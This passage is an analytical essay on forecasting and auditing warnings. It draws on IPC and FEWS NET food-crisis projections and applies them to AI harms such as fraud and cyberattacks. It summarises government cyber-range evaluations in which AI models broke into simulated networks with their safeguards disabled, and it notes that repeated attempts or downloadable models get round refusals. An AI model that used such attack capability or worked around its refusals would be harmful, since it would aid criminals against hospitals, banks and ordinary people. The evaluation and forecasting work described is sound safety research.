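Several research groups now train models to predict IPC phases from data that arrive more often than household surveys. Balashankar and colleagues used more than 11 million news articles from 1980 to 2020. They identified nearly 170 expressions for risks such as pests, drought and rising prices, then tracked how often these appeared for each place and month. Their model predicts phases for districts in 37 countries up to 12 months ahead, and they report 46 percent higher accuracy than existing systems.

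News mentions of pests in Yambio, a county in South Sudan, peaked in September 2016 during the spread of the fall armyworm, a crop-eating caterpillar. Five months later the county moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3. The news model predicted the change three months ahead, while a satellite vegetation index detected the damage only one month before the change.

Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute and their partners predict food crises from prices, weather, conflict and other regularly updated data. Their latest model covers 52 countries, and they tested it on data from 2025, which they had left out of its training. Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* reports that the model correctly identified 92.9 percent of areas in Phase 3 or worse for the present, 87.4 percent three months ahead and 88.7 percent six months ahead (its sensitivity). The share of its alerts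 that were correct (its precision) was about 61 percent for the present and 70 percent at three months. For every 100 areas in crisis three months later, the model would therefore have flagged 87 and raised about 37 false alarms.

Surprisingly, sensitivity hardly falls as the horizon lengthens. This may be because many areas are in crisis year after year, so a model that uses past crises as an input can often be right by predicting that they will continue. Predicting that an area will *enter* a crisis is harder, and these averages don't show how well the model does this.

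The World Bank has a model in use in Somalia and Yemen. Its team leader reports in Food Tank that the model captures past crisis conditions with about 80 percent accuracy. This is a weaker test than predicting a year whose data were not used to build the model.

All of these models need earlier IPC classifications to train on. One version of the food institute's model used more than 13,000 observations from 38 countries. An AI body would start with none, so it would have to rely on written assumptions for its first few years. It would also need to classify consistently during that time if it wanted a useful training record later.

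### What could give lead time for AI harm

Analysts can observe some causes of AI harm in advance, although it doesn't follow the seasons as harvests do. They could look at what models can do in tests, when developers release them, how many people use them, how much they cost, and how soon models that anyone can download match them.

Tests provide the earliest information. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out its "Critical" cyber rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal. A hospital that reads such an announcement has some time to install updates and check its backups, but it can't learn from the announcement who will misuse the model, or how often.

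The interval between a test and a release may also be very short. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched it within about a week, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the institute published its results on 1 December. A working group with confidential access would have had a few days' notice from this test, but an organisation that relied on the published results would have seen them only after the launch.

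Adoption is slower and easier to track, as ChatGPT's growth over two years showed. But surveys don't reach criminals who use AI for fraud, so analysts would have to estimate that use from police seizures, advertisements for scam tools and samples of cases.

Price affects how many attempts are worth making. A fraudster breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the average takings from a successful one. In an invented example, if a convincing phone call costs $2 and a successful one brings in $500, one call in 250 has to succeed. If automation cuts the cost to 20 cents, one in 2,500 is enough. It would then be worth calling people whom criminals used to ignore as too cautious or too poor, so a fall in price could be an early sign of a rise in attempts.

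The lag before open-weight models catch up with closed ones may be the closest AI equivalent to a failed harvest, because it lets analysts project from an event that has already happened. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests and ban accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for downloaded copies. Once a closed model has shown a dangerous ability, analysts can add the usual lag to estimate when people will be able to use that ability without those restrictions. The lag differs between tasks and may shorten, so a projection should state the figure it uses.

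### Eight months of cyber tests

The AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, show how quickly a reasonable assumption can become false. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended network, in April. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version doubled the success rate and also completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in.

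| Range | Model | Successful attempts | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of the same model | 6 of 10 | |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of the same model | 3 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

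Constantin quotes the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Suppose a working group had published an eight-month projection in May, assuming that AI agents could break into weakly defended networks but not well-defended ones. The assumption was wrong by 13 November at the latest, seven weeks before the period ended. An update trigger would have served readers better than the end date. If the group had promised to revise its projection whenever a model completed a cyber range that no earlier model had completed, the success on Cooling Tower would already have prompted a revision.

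A projection of harm can still be right even if its assumption about capability is false. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Attackers also may not choose to use a new ability, just as they exploit only a few of the software flaws that researchers publish.

The result also depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 percent of tasks that required it to evade detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two evaluations may be compatible, since a model that is often detected could still succeed on an unmonitored network. Banks monitor their networks, so a projection for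 them should give considerable weight to the evasion score.

The best models already succeed at Zero Energy every time, so it can no longer show whether a new model is more likely to succeed. The time and cost can still fall, as they did by more than half between the two Astra models. For cyberattacks, three months seems about the longest projection worth publishing, and only with triggers linked to new test results. Projections for fraud can probably cover six months, because criminals have to recruit people, find victims and move money as well as obtain a model.

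### Human and machine forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 comparison, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

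Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. Bots have done even better elsewhere. The forecaster de Neufville had doubted a year earlier that language models could compete, but writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they drew roughly level with skilled forecasters in July on another benchmark, ForecastBench. In late August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

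A working group could use both kinds of forecaster to test its assumptions. Each assumption would need to be specific enough for a forecaster to score, such as "all major banks will delay large first payments by 1 January" rather than "fraud will get worse". Bots could estimate the probability of every assumption each morning at little cost, and analysts could reconsider the projection if any probability fell sharply. The group would have to choose its forecasters by their record, because Wilson found that adding weak forecasters made the result much worse, with a team of all 274 bots trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

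Even good forecasters can't replace missing data. If nobody measures how many older people lost their savings, there is no way to score a forecast of that number, whether it comes from a bot or an official.

### An illustrative fraud projection

The following projection is for an imaginary country of 40 million adults, and all its numbers are invented. It applies the illustrative fraud phases and their 1 percent threshold to fraud of every kind.

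| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Current phase | Phase 3 nationally, with 2 percent of adults in Phase 3 or worse; Phase 4 for adults over 75 |
| Most likely phase | Unchanged for both groups, but with about 2.5 percent of all adults in Phase 3 or worse by the end of June |
| Evidence | A random survey of adults from September 2026, nine months old when the period ends; monthly data from banks and phone companies |
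| Assumptions | Attempts rise by 40 percent as cloned voices and automated calls get cheaper; people still conduct most of the longer conversations with victims |
| Safeguards counted | A 24-hour delay on large first payments, which the banks have tested and must apply from 1 January; it lowers the number of people harmed per attempt by 15 percent |
| Safeguards not counted | A bill requiring phone companies to block faked caller numbers, which parliament has not passed |
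| Update triggers | Attempts exceed the assumed level by a quarter for two months; banks postpone the payment delay; police find that AI ran the whole scam in over 10 percent of sampled cases; a leak exposes the account details of a million customers |

In 2026, 800,000 adults suffered losses that put them in Phase 3 or worse, 350,000 of them in the first half of the year and 450,000 in the second. Under the assumptions, the projected number for the next six months is 450,000 × 1.4 × 0.85, or about 535,000. Adding the second half of 2026 gives 985,000 for the year to June 2027, about 2.5 percent of adults, if nobody is a victim twice. If a quarter of these people are in Phase 4 or worse, as in 2026, that group is 0.6 percent of adults, so the country stays in Phase 3.

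The phase depends on losses over a whole year, so nearly half of the projected victims have already lost their money when the period begins. This makes the projection more reliable but the phase slow to respond, so the group should publish the six-month figure too.

The 40 percent rise in attempts is the least reliable number. Phone companies can count the calls they block but not the ones they miss, so better blocking would look like a rise in fraud. If attempts rose by 80 percent instead, the total would be about 1.14 million, or 2.8 percent of adults. An error that large wouldn't change the phase, but it would be too large for an official planning hardship grants.

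Projections treat safeguards as the IPC treats food aid. They exclude a law that parliament may pass, just as the IPC excludes food that someone has only requested. They also exclude a filter that a developer has promised until it is working and someone has measured its effect. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts could count that improvement, but not as a 91.5 percent reduction in harm. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, a person who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Banning suspicious accounts would reduce those odds, but a person who switched to a downloadable model would avoid Astra's refusals altogether.

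### When the worst outcome is unlikely

The fraud projection describes what will probably happen, but a reader might also want to know how bad things could get. IPC analysts may describe better and worse scenarios in the text, though not on the map. A worse scenario for the imaginary country might read: "If criminals automate whole scams with downloadable models and banks postpone the payment delay, the country could reach Phase 4 by the end of June."

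Before writing this, the analysts would have to calculate that, without the delay, three times as many attempts would harm 1.35 million people in six months and put about 1.1 percent of adults in Phase 4 or worse over the year. But they would follow the IPC's practice and leave that figure out. IPC (2025) defines a "risk of famine" as a worst case with a reasonable and realistic chance of occurring, and does not let analysts attach a population estimate to it. The restriction makes sense because a newspaper would probably report the larger number as the forecast.

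FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine (IPC Phase 5)* (2023) explains when to issue a public warning about a scenario worse than the most likely one. Analysts rate the likelihood of that scenario as very low, low, moderate, high or very high, and announce a risk of famine only if it is moderate. If it were high or very high, famine would be the most likely outcome and they would classify it as famine. Severe drought is always possible in the Horn of Africa, for instance, but a permanent warning there would not help donors identify which years to worry about. FEWS NET therefore warns only when a severe drought is moderately likely within the projection period and could credibly cause a famine.

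The same rule of publishing only the most likely scenario would hide much of the danger from AI. Suppose a harm has a 95 percent chance of affecting 1,000 people and a 5 percent chance of affecting 100,000. The likely outcome contributes 950 people to the expected total, and the unlikely one contributes 5,000. A body that followed the rule would be right 19 times out of 20 but would leave out most of the expected harm. Similarly, if ten independent disasters each have a 5 percent chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent, yet none of them would appear in a most likely scenario.

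The phase should still be based on the most likely scenario, because officials need one expected situation to plan for, and a phase that reflected every imaginable disaster would always be severe. But for harms that are very large or irreversible, an AI body should also publish worse scenarios that are less likely than the ones FEWS NET publishes. It could give each scenario's probability as a percentage instead of a word like "moderate", and name the event that would make the scenario more likely. Dangers that stay roughly constant could go in a separate annual assessment, so that the regular warnings would still indicate a change.

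Analysts can also warn of a risk to avoid a harder decision. The Famine Review Committee has found a risk of famine in several places, including southwestern Somalia in 2022, according to the World Peace Foundation. In such cases the term means that famine may occur in the future. But the Sudanese working group also applied it to Zamzam when, by FEWS NET's analysis, famine had already begun there. An AI review committee that receives such a warning should therefore first check whether the harm has already happened.

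## Checking whether the warnings were right

Once a projection has expired, anyone can compare it with what happened. The self-assessments and external reviews in the IPC's quality assurance mainly check whether the analysts followed the protocols. A team could follow every protocol and still project a famine that never comes. Researchers have therefore studied accuracy separately, mostly by comparing projections with the phases that analysts assigned later.

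### Accuracy without a true answer

No instrument measures food insecurity the way a rain gauge measures rain. In 2022 the IPC commissioned the first external study of its accuracy. According to the resulting report, *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, the ideal test would compare each classification with what everyone in the area had experienced. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers instead tested whether the classifications were consistent with the IPC manual's guidance, the survey indicators behind them and earlier projections.

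In a summary of the study, EDGE Lab (2024), a Santa Barbara research group whose members took part, reported that the phases agreed closely with the manual, but that working groups tended to count fewer people in Phase 3 or worse than the indicators suggested. The projections were not consistently too severe or too mild compared with later classifications. The researchers advised the IPC to repeat the study after five years.

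The same analysts usually produce both the projection and the later classification, which weakens the comparison between them. If they always underestimate the severity of hunger shown by a certain diet survey, the two will agree and both will be wrong. Analysts may also hesitate to contradict their own forecast. The "accuracy" in most of these studies is therefore agreement between an institution's forecast and its later judgement.

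### How often FEWS NET was right

Most of the research covers FEWS NET. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found its projections for Ethiopia mostly accurate, but accuracy varied between regions and had not improved over time. Results were mixed when an area moved from food security into crisis, when a warning is most useful.

*Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extended the comparison to the Greater Horn of Africa. They found that uncertainty about the weather mattered about twice as much as conflict. FEWS NET was better at predicting moves into crisis in areas where they happened often, possibly because analysts there understood the causes.

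*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) checked projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 and found them 84 percent accurate. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that this figure fell sharply in severe food crises. It also ran its own test on 24 African countries and Yemen, using reports published since 2016. It compared each near-term projection with the phase the next report gave as current, then did the same for three simple rules that require no analysis.

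| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FEWS NET's projection | 78% |
| Repeat the last phase | 76% |
| Take the worse of the last two phases | 74% |
| Repeat the phase from the same season last year | 67% |

Someone who always predicted no change would have been wrong 24 times in 100, and FEWS NET was wrong 22 times, so its analysts made only about a twelfth fewer errors. This comparison probably understates their value, because an average over all areas doesn't show who did better in the areas that changed, the ones donors most need to know about.

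The difference between 84 and 78 percent doesn't show that FEWS NET got worse, because the two studies counted areas differently. Backer and Billing divided the map into equal squares, so a large herding region counted many times, while Bertetti and colleagues counted it once. Neither method accounts for how many people live in an area. Bertetti and colleagues did find a decline of about 3 percent from 2020 onwards within their own data.

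Accuracy varied much more between countries. It was about 92 percent in Uganda and Cameroon, 60 percent in South Sudan and 57 percent in Somalia. Uganda is easy to predict because most of it has enough food most of the time. In South Sudan, violence often broke out without warning. In Somalia in late 2019, analysts expected the drought to continue, but unusually heavy rain caused floods and drove people from their homes.

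Nearly all the projections, 98.7 percent, were within one phase of the later result. But an error of one phase can be serious, since only one phase separates "Stressed" from "Crisis", where "urgent action" begins. The pandemic led to errors in both directions. Forecasts made before the lockdowns underestimated hunger in East Africa, but in the summer of 2020 FEWS NET overestimated the effects of COVID-19, projecting Emergency in parts of Yemen and Sudan where the next assessment found milder conditions.

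### FEWS NET and the IPC in Somalia

In June 2026, Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues published *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action*, the first study to compare the accuracy of both systems. They matched each system's projections for Somali districts from 2017 to 2025 with that system's later assessments.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Projected phase was correct | 61.8% | 64.5% |
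| Projected phase was too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projected phase was too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Usual lead time | 4–8 months | 1–6 months |

The IPC's projections covered a nearer period, so its small advantage doesn't show that it forecasts better. The study also compared only 12 pairs of IPC periods, against 24 for FEWS NET.

Both systems were least reliable for the more severe phases. When they projected Phase 3 or 4, they were right less than half the time, and when they projected Phase 4, the outcome was more often a milder phase than Phase 4 itself. In some districts FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or 5 for 20 to 30 percent of months, while the IPC did so for 10 percent at most. The two systems' assessments of current conditions were almost identical on average, so the difference came from the analysts' projections.

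The largest overestimates came towards the end of major droughts or just after them. Seyffer and colleagues suggest that analysts expected the effects of drought to last longer than they did, and that a cautious early warning system may reasonably lean towards severity. Aid could also explain some of the errors, because it peaks when a drought is at its worst. Their method can't distinguish a forecast that was too pessimistic from one that prompted people to prevent the harm.

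The overestimates in Somalia don't contradict the study the IPC commissioned, which found no consistent error in either direction across many countries. A tendency in one country can disappear in an international average. An AI body should expect the same when it averages across types of harm, so it should publish its accuracy for each type as well as overall.

### Counting too few hungry people

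Many people who use the IPC's figures suspect that they are too high. For the commissioned study, researchers interviewed 21 people who knew the system well, including donors and analysts. The interviewees often said that working groups inflated their estimates to attract money. When the researchers checked the data, they found that the estimates were systematically too low, as they report in Lentz and colleagues (2025), *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*.

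The first test by Lentz and colleagues used 9,394 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Working groups usually round the share of people in Phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5 percent. Under the twenty percent rule, an area with 15 percent is in Phase 2 and an area with 20 percent is in Phase 3. If that boundary didn't influence analysts, the number of areas at each value should rise and fall smoothly. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the data, leaving out values near the boundary in turn, and compared the curve with the actual number of areas at each value.

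| Share of people in Phase 3 or worse | Number of areas, compared with the smooth curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The gap at 20 percent is small enough to be chance, but the other gaps are too large. The surplus at 15 percent roughly equals the combined shortage at the three higher values, as if analysts had moved doubtful areas to just below the line. If the curve is right, about a third of the areas recorded at 15 percent should have been recorded at higher values, since 46 of every 146 are surplus. In their manuscript, Lentz and colleagues also write that 46 percent of *all* areas in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3. That overstates the error, because the surplus is only among areas recorded at 15 percent.

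For 1,849 assessments, the researchers also had the survey indicators the analysts had used. They averaged the estimates from these indicators and got 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse. The working groups had counted 226.9 million, a shortfall of 66.2 million, or more than a fifth. The shortfall appeared in 14 of 15 countries. By a rough calculation, only about 6.5 percent of the shortfall came from areas near the 20 percent line, so reluctance to cross that line can't be the main cause.

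The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks committees fear being accused of exaggerating, so "when in doubt, they undercount", according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. Analysts may also have allowed for food aid on its way, but the researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where the evidence was weak.

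An average of indicators can also be wrong. The IPC trains its analysts not to take a simple average, and in Tete in Mozambique they had good reason to discount a diet score that was poor even in normal years. Lentz and colleagues removed each indicator in turn and still found an undercount, so no single misleading indicator explains it. But they can't rule out that local analysts were often right to choose a lower number. The study is therefore stronger evidence against widespread exaggeration than for a precise total of 66 million uncounted people.

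If current classifications are too mild, some projections that were scored as too severe may have been correct. The problem could be worse at the top of the scale, because analysts need more evidence to classify a famine. *Rethinking current famine classification* argues that the system can't recognise mass starvation until it is well advanced. In Gaza, about 95 percent of people were in Phase 3 or worse between December 2023 and October 2025, but the Famine Review Committee lacked reliable figures for deaths and delayed its conclusion. A scorer who treated the official classification as correct would count an early famine warning as a false alarm until the death figures arrived.

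### How a forecast can score 90 percent and detect nothing

Even with perfect data on the outcome, overall accuracy can be a misleading score. Suppose analysts make 1,000 projections, each for one area and one period, and conditions get worse in 100 cases and stay the same in the rest. The following table compares three invented teams.

| | Silent team | Cautious team | Alert team |
|---|---|---|---|
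| Warnings issued | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| False alarms | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Areas that got worse without a warning | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 91% | 86% |
| Share of worsening areas detected | 0% | 30% | 80% |
| Share of warnings that were correct | – | 60% | 40% |

The alert team is the least accurate, below even a team that never warns anyone, but it warns of 80 of the 100 deteriorations. It raises 100 more false alarms than the cautious team and misses 50 fewer deteriorations, so it is the better choice if missing a deterioration does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true of hunger in most cases. For AI it would depend on the response, because a false alarm that leads a bank to check its new payees does far less harm than one that leads a hospital to disconnect its network.

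One way to build such a preference into a score is the F2 score, which gives more weight to detection than to avoiding false alarms. With detection D and the share of correct warnings P, both written as fractions, the formula is:

F2 = 5 × P × D / (4 × P + D)

The cautious team scores 0.33 and the alert team 0.67, out of 1. Food Security Portal reports F2 scores of 0.83 to 0.84 for the food institute's prediction model. Those scores are not comparable with the invented teams' scores, because the institute tested for areas in crisis, not areas getting worse.

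Analysts can also give probabilities instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the alert team had given a 40 percent chance to each of the 200 areas it warned about, and a 2.5 percent chance to each of the other 800.

| Forecast | Brier score |
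|---|---|
| Alert team's warnings, treated as certain | 0.140 |
| No area will get worse | 0.100 |
| Every area has a 10 percent chance of getting worse | 0.090 |
| 40 percent for 200 areas, 2.5 percent for the rest | 0.0675 |

The alert team has the same information in the first row as in the last. It scores worse than someone who predicts no change when it presents its warnings as certain, but a quarter better than a forecaster who knows only the average rate when it gives honest probabilities. Analysts also can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an analyst believes that the chance of an event is q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. This would help with the fear of accusations that Baylis describes, because an unsure analyst could report 40 percent and have no reason to round it down.

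### A warning that may have prevented the famine

In September 2022 the IPC projected a famine in southern Somalia for October to December unless aid arrived urgently. The groups at risk were farming and herding households in Baidoa and Burhakaba districts and displaced people in Baidoa town. In December it again projected famine for these groups, and it expected nearly 8.3 million people across the country to be in Phase 3 or worse between April and June 2023. No famine classification followed. In February 2023 the IPC concluded that large-scale aid would probably avert a famine, and its April update put about 6.6 million people in Phase 3 or worse.

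Aid had increased since July, and by December food assistance was reaching 5.8 million people. A simple scorecard would leave this out and record a false alarm and an overestimate of 1.7 million people. Humanitarian funding for Somalia was higher in 2022 than in the food crises of 2011 and 2017. Buchanan-Smith, Cocking and Moallin (2023), in *Independent Review of the IPC in Somalia*, consider it highly likely that the IPC's warnings contributed to this. They reviewed how the IPC worked there, not whether its results were accurate, and did not try to measure how much the warnings influenced donors.

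Hope Michelson, who worked with Lentz and Baylis, told UC Santa Barbara that if the assessments are "correct and effective, they're always wrong". By contrast, an earlier study that Seyffer and colleagues summarise found that FEWS NET gave timely and accurate warnings about Somalia in 2011, but decision-makers failed to act on them and a famine followed. Someone who scored the warnings without accounting for aid would rate those from 2011 above those from 2022, even though the 2022 warnings probably saved more lives.

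Aid could also be used to excuse any failed warning. A fair scorer would first check the warning's assumptions. The December projection assumed that aid would shrink, but in April 2023 the IPC reported that sustained assistance was still preventing worse outcomes. Since the assumption was false, the scorer should record the projection as untested and neither credit nor blame the analysts for it. The scorer could then check for the events that should come before a famine. If harvests had failed and malnutrition was rising before most of the aid arrived, the warning was at least reasonable. If neither had happened, aid would be a poor explanation for why no famine occurred.

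Comparing places that received more aid with places that received less can make aid look ineffective even when it helped. Agencies usually send the most aid to the worst areas, which may still end up hungrier than their neighbours. The comparison works better where something unrelated to hunger, such as a broken bridge, determined who got help first.

The exclamation mark on FEWS NET's maps is useful here because analysts must say where aid is making a difference before they know the outcome. The mark remains a judgement, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the aid, but it would stop analysts from claiming afterwards that aid had saved an area they had never marked.

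### What the 2024 deepfake warnings left open

Warnings about AI harm can be hard to judge even after the event. Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI, would mislead voters. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a recorded phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. A warning that someone would try to deceive voters with a deepfake was correct, but it is much harder to judge a warning that deepfakes would change the result of an election. A list of known deepfakes doesn't show how many people believed them, or how many of those people then voted differently.

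A version that someone could score might have read: "There is a 20 percent chance that, in a random survey in the week after the election, at least 5 percent of voters will say they believe a false event shown in a deepfake." The survey would also have to cover false stories spread without AI, since voters believed rumours long before deepfakes existed. The forecasters would have to state which precautions they expected from social media companies and election officials. Otherwise, after a quiet election, people would argue over whether the danger had been invented or the precautions had worked, with no way to prove either.

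### An audit for AI warnings

An AI body could avoid some of these problems by arranging the audit before issuing its first warning. The design below is an illustration.

On the day of each release, an outside organisation such as a university library would archive the projection, its assumptions and its update triggers, so that nobody could later change the wording to fit the outcome. The archive would also keep every update as a separate forecast. Scorers should group forecasts by lead time, because an update issued a week before the forecast period ends will usually be more accurate than the original but less useful.

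The group would also choose in advance the data used to determine the outcome. Food analysts have had trouble with this. According to *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026), Uganda's change from FEWS NET's classification to the IPC's added 3.3 million people to its Phase 3 count. A careless scorer would mistake that for a sudden crisis. The World Food Programme also conducted about 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million a year earlier, so some later assessments will be based on less evidence. For fraud, the group could measure the outcome with the same random survey of adults every year, with funding secured several years ahead. Incident databases would be a poor choice because their counts depend so much on press interest.

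The scorers should not be members of the working group. A national audit office could calculate the scores, but someone must also judge which phase was actually reached, and the analysts who made the projection shouldn't do this alone. A second team could classify the same evidence without seeing the projection. If the two teams chose different phases in a fifth of cases, readers would know that even a very good forecaster could not expect to score much above 80 percent. In the food sector, the World Food Programme (WFP) commissioned researchers at Tulane University to compare IPC results with those of a second method, WFP's own tool, which uses an algorithm to classify households. The comparison covered 22 datasets from 11 countries, and the study recommended continuing to rely on the IPC for national and global figures.

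Each projection's accuracy should be compared with that of simple rules, as in Bertetti and colleagues' study. Predicting "no change" is a fair baseline for famine analysts, but may be too weak for AI. If the number of people who use chatbots doubles every year, almost any forecaster who expects more harm will be more accurate than that rule. A second rule should therefore assume that the most recent trend continues.

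The illustrative fraud projection for January to June 2027 shows how an audit might work. It put the imaginary country in Phase 3, with losses forecast to push about 535,000 adults into Phase 3 or worse during those six months. Suppose the later survey found 480,000.

| | Forecast | Outcome (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National phase | 3 | 3 | Correct |
| Adults newly in Phase 3 or worse, by the group's projection | 535,000 | 480,000 | 11% too high |
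| The same number, by the no-change rule | 450,000 | 480,000 | 6% too low |
| Rise in attempts at fraud | 40% | 60% | Too low |
| Reduction in harm from delaying payments | 15% | About 33% | Too low |

The analysts forecast the correct phase, but both their assumptions were wrong, and the errors partly cancelled out. Repeating the previous half-year's number would have been more accurate than their forecast. One such result proves little, but if it happened for several years, the group should stop publishing its own number until it understood why.

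The banks' payment delay raises the same question as the aid in Somalia. The projection had counted the delay, so nobody could later excuse a wrong projection just by pointing out that the delay existed. To measure its effect, the banks could introduce it in stages, in random order, and compare customers who already had it with those still waiting. Leaving some customers unprotected for a few weeks would be hard to justify if every bank were ready, but banks rarely finish such changes on the same day. When some customers have to wait anyway, choosing the order at random would do little extra harm.

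A new body would also have few results to score. Suppose it published 15 projections twice a year and a tenth of them concerned harms that then got worse. It would have three deteriorations a year to detect, and catching two instead of one would raise its detection rate from 33 to 67 percent. The audit would have to combine several years of results before the rate was informative. In the meantime, scorers could check the projections' assumptions. If each projection gave probabilities for ten assumptions, there would be 300 Brier scores a year, although many would depend on the same events and so provide less information than 300 independent tests.

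An audit can do little to check warnings about very rare disasters. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a two-in-three chance that it won't have happened after 20 years. A body that gave the right probability every year would probably look alarmist throughout. Scorers could instead check its shorter-term forecasts, such as whether a model would pass a test of dangerous capabilities by a certain date or whether a safeguard would fail. Good results would give some reason to trust the body's judgement about the disaster, but they would not confirm the 2 percent estimate.

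The body should publish its misses as prominently as its warnings. In January 2026 an IPC update for Madagascar, reproduced by Food Security Portal (2026), estimated that more than 1.57 million people were in Phase 3 or worse and reported that conditions were worse than in the July 2025 projection. It listed extreme weather, political crisis and reduced aid as causes. An AI body could open each report with a similar comparison. It would also need to list serious harms for which it had made no projection, since its score would otherwise omit them.

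## From a warning to action

The IPC manual states that a classification does not guarantee action, because the decisions that follow are made in a separate process. The manual describes a cycle of five stages. IPC analysts carry out only the first, situation analysis, which establishes how severe a crisis is, where it is and what is driving it. Response analysis then compares possible remedies, planning arranges money and transport, and delivery and evaluation follow.

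The analysts who classify a food crisis often lack the knowledge needed to decide what aid to send. The right form of aid depends on roads, security, local traders and available funds, and a nutritionist may know little about any of these. Keeping classification separate from decisions about aid probably also protects the analysis. If a government had to release money whenever its working group chose Phase 4, its officials would have a reason to argue for Phase 3.

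The drawback is that nobody has to respond to the analysts' findings. The manual says that countries do not always time their analyses to inform their own decisions, so a good report can arrive after a ministry has settled its plans. It also warns decision-makers against waiting for a famine classification, because many people will have died by then. They are supposed to act on Phase 4 or on a projection of famine.

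### Somalia, 2010 to 2012

In August 2010, FEWS NET and the Somalia unit that had created the IPC warned of drought in the Horn of Africa, because La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific Ocean, would probably bring poor rains from October. The rains failed, and by early 2011 the analysts counted 2.4 million Somalis in crisis. In March they warned that parts of the south could fall into famine if the next rains failed too. Those rains were also poor, and on 20 July the United Nations declared a famine in two southern areas. By September it had spread to six.

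The first warning came 11 months before the declaration, and the warning of famine came four months before it. Donors sharply increased funding only after the declaration. Checchi and Robinson estimated in a 2013 study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and FEWS NET that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including about 133,000 children under five. By most accounts, roughly half the deaths occurred before the declaration.

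Slow donors were only part of the cause. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled most of southern Somalia and had banned several aid agencies, and the World Food Programme had suspended its work there in January 2010. Agencies also feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism laws if al-Shabaab took some of their aid. Earlier money might therefore have achieved less than in a peaceful country. But after the famine declaration, agencies got cash to more than a million people through local traders and money-transfer companies, so some help had been possible earlier.

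Officials also had reasons to wait for a declaration. They might have to explain the waste if they spent millions on a famine that never came, but if they waited, they could point out that everyone else had too.

### Money agreed in advance

Since 2011, aid organisations have expanded schemes that settle this decision before a crisis. The funder and the agencies agree on a measurable trigger, a plan and a sum of money. When the trigger is met, the funder releases the money without a new appeal. In 2020 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund released $15 million for Somalia under such a scheme, whose triggers used projections of how many people would be in Phase 3 or worse.

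Some of the best evidence comes from floods in Bangladesh. In July 2020, after a river forecast passed an agreed level, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households, mostly before the water peaked. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that the programme had not managed to pay. Those that got the money were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they were still eating better three months later. The study shows that early cash helped, but it provides less evidence that early cash helps more than the same amount sent a few weeks later.

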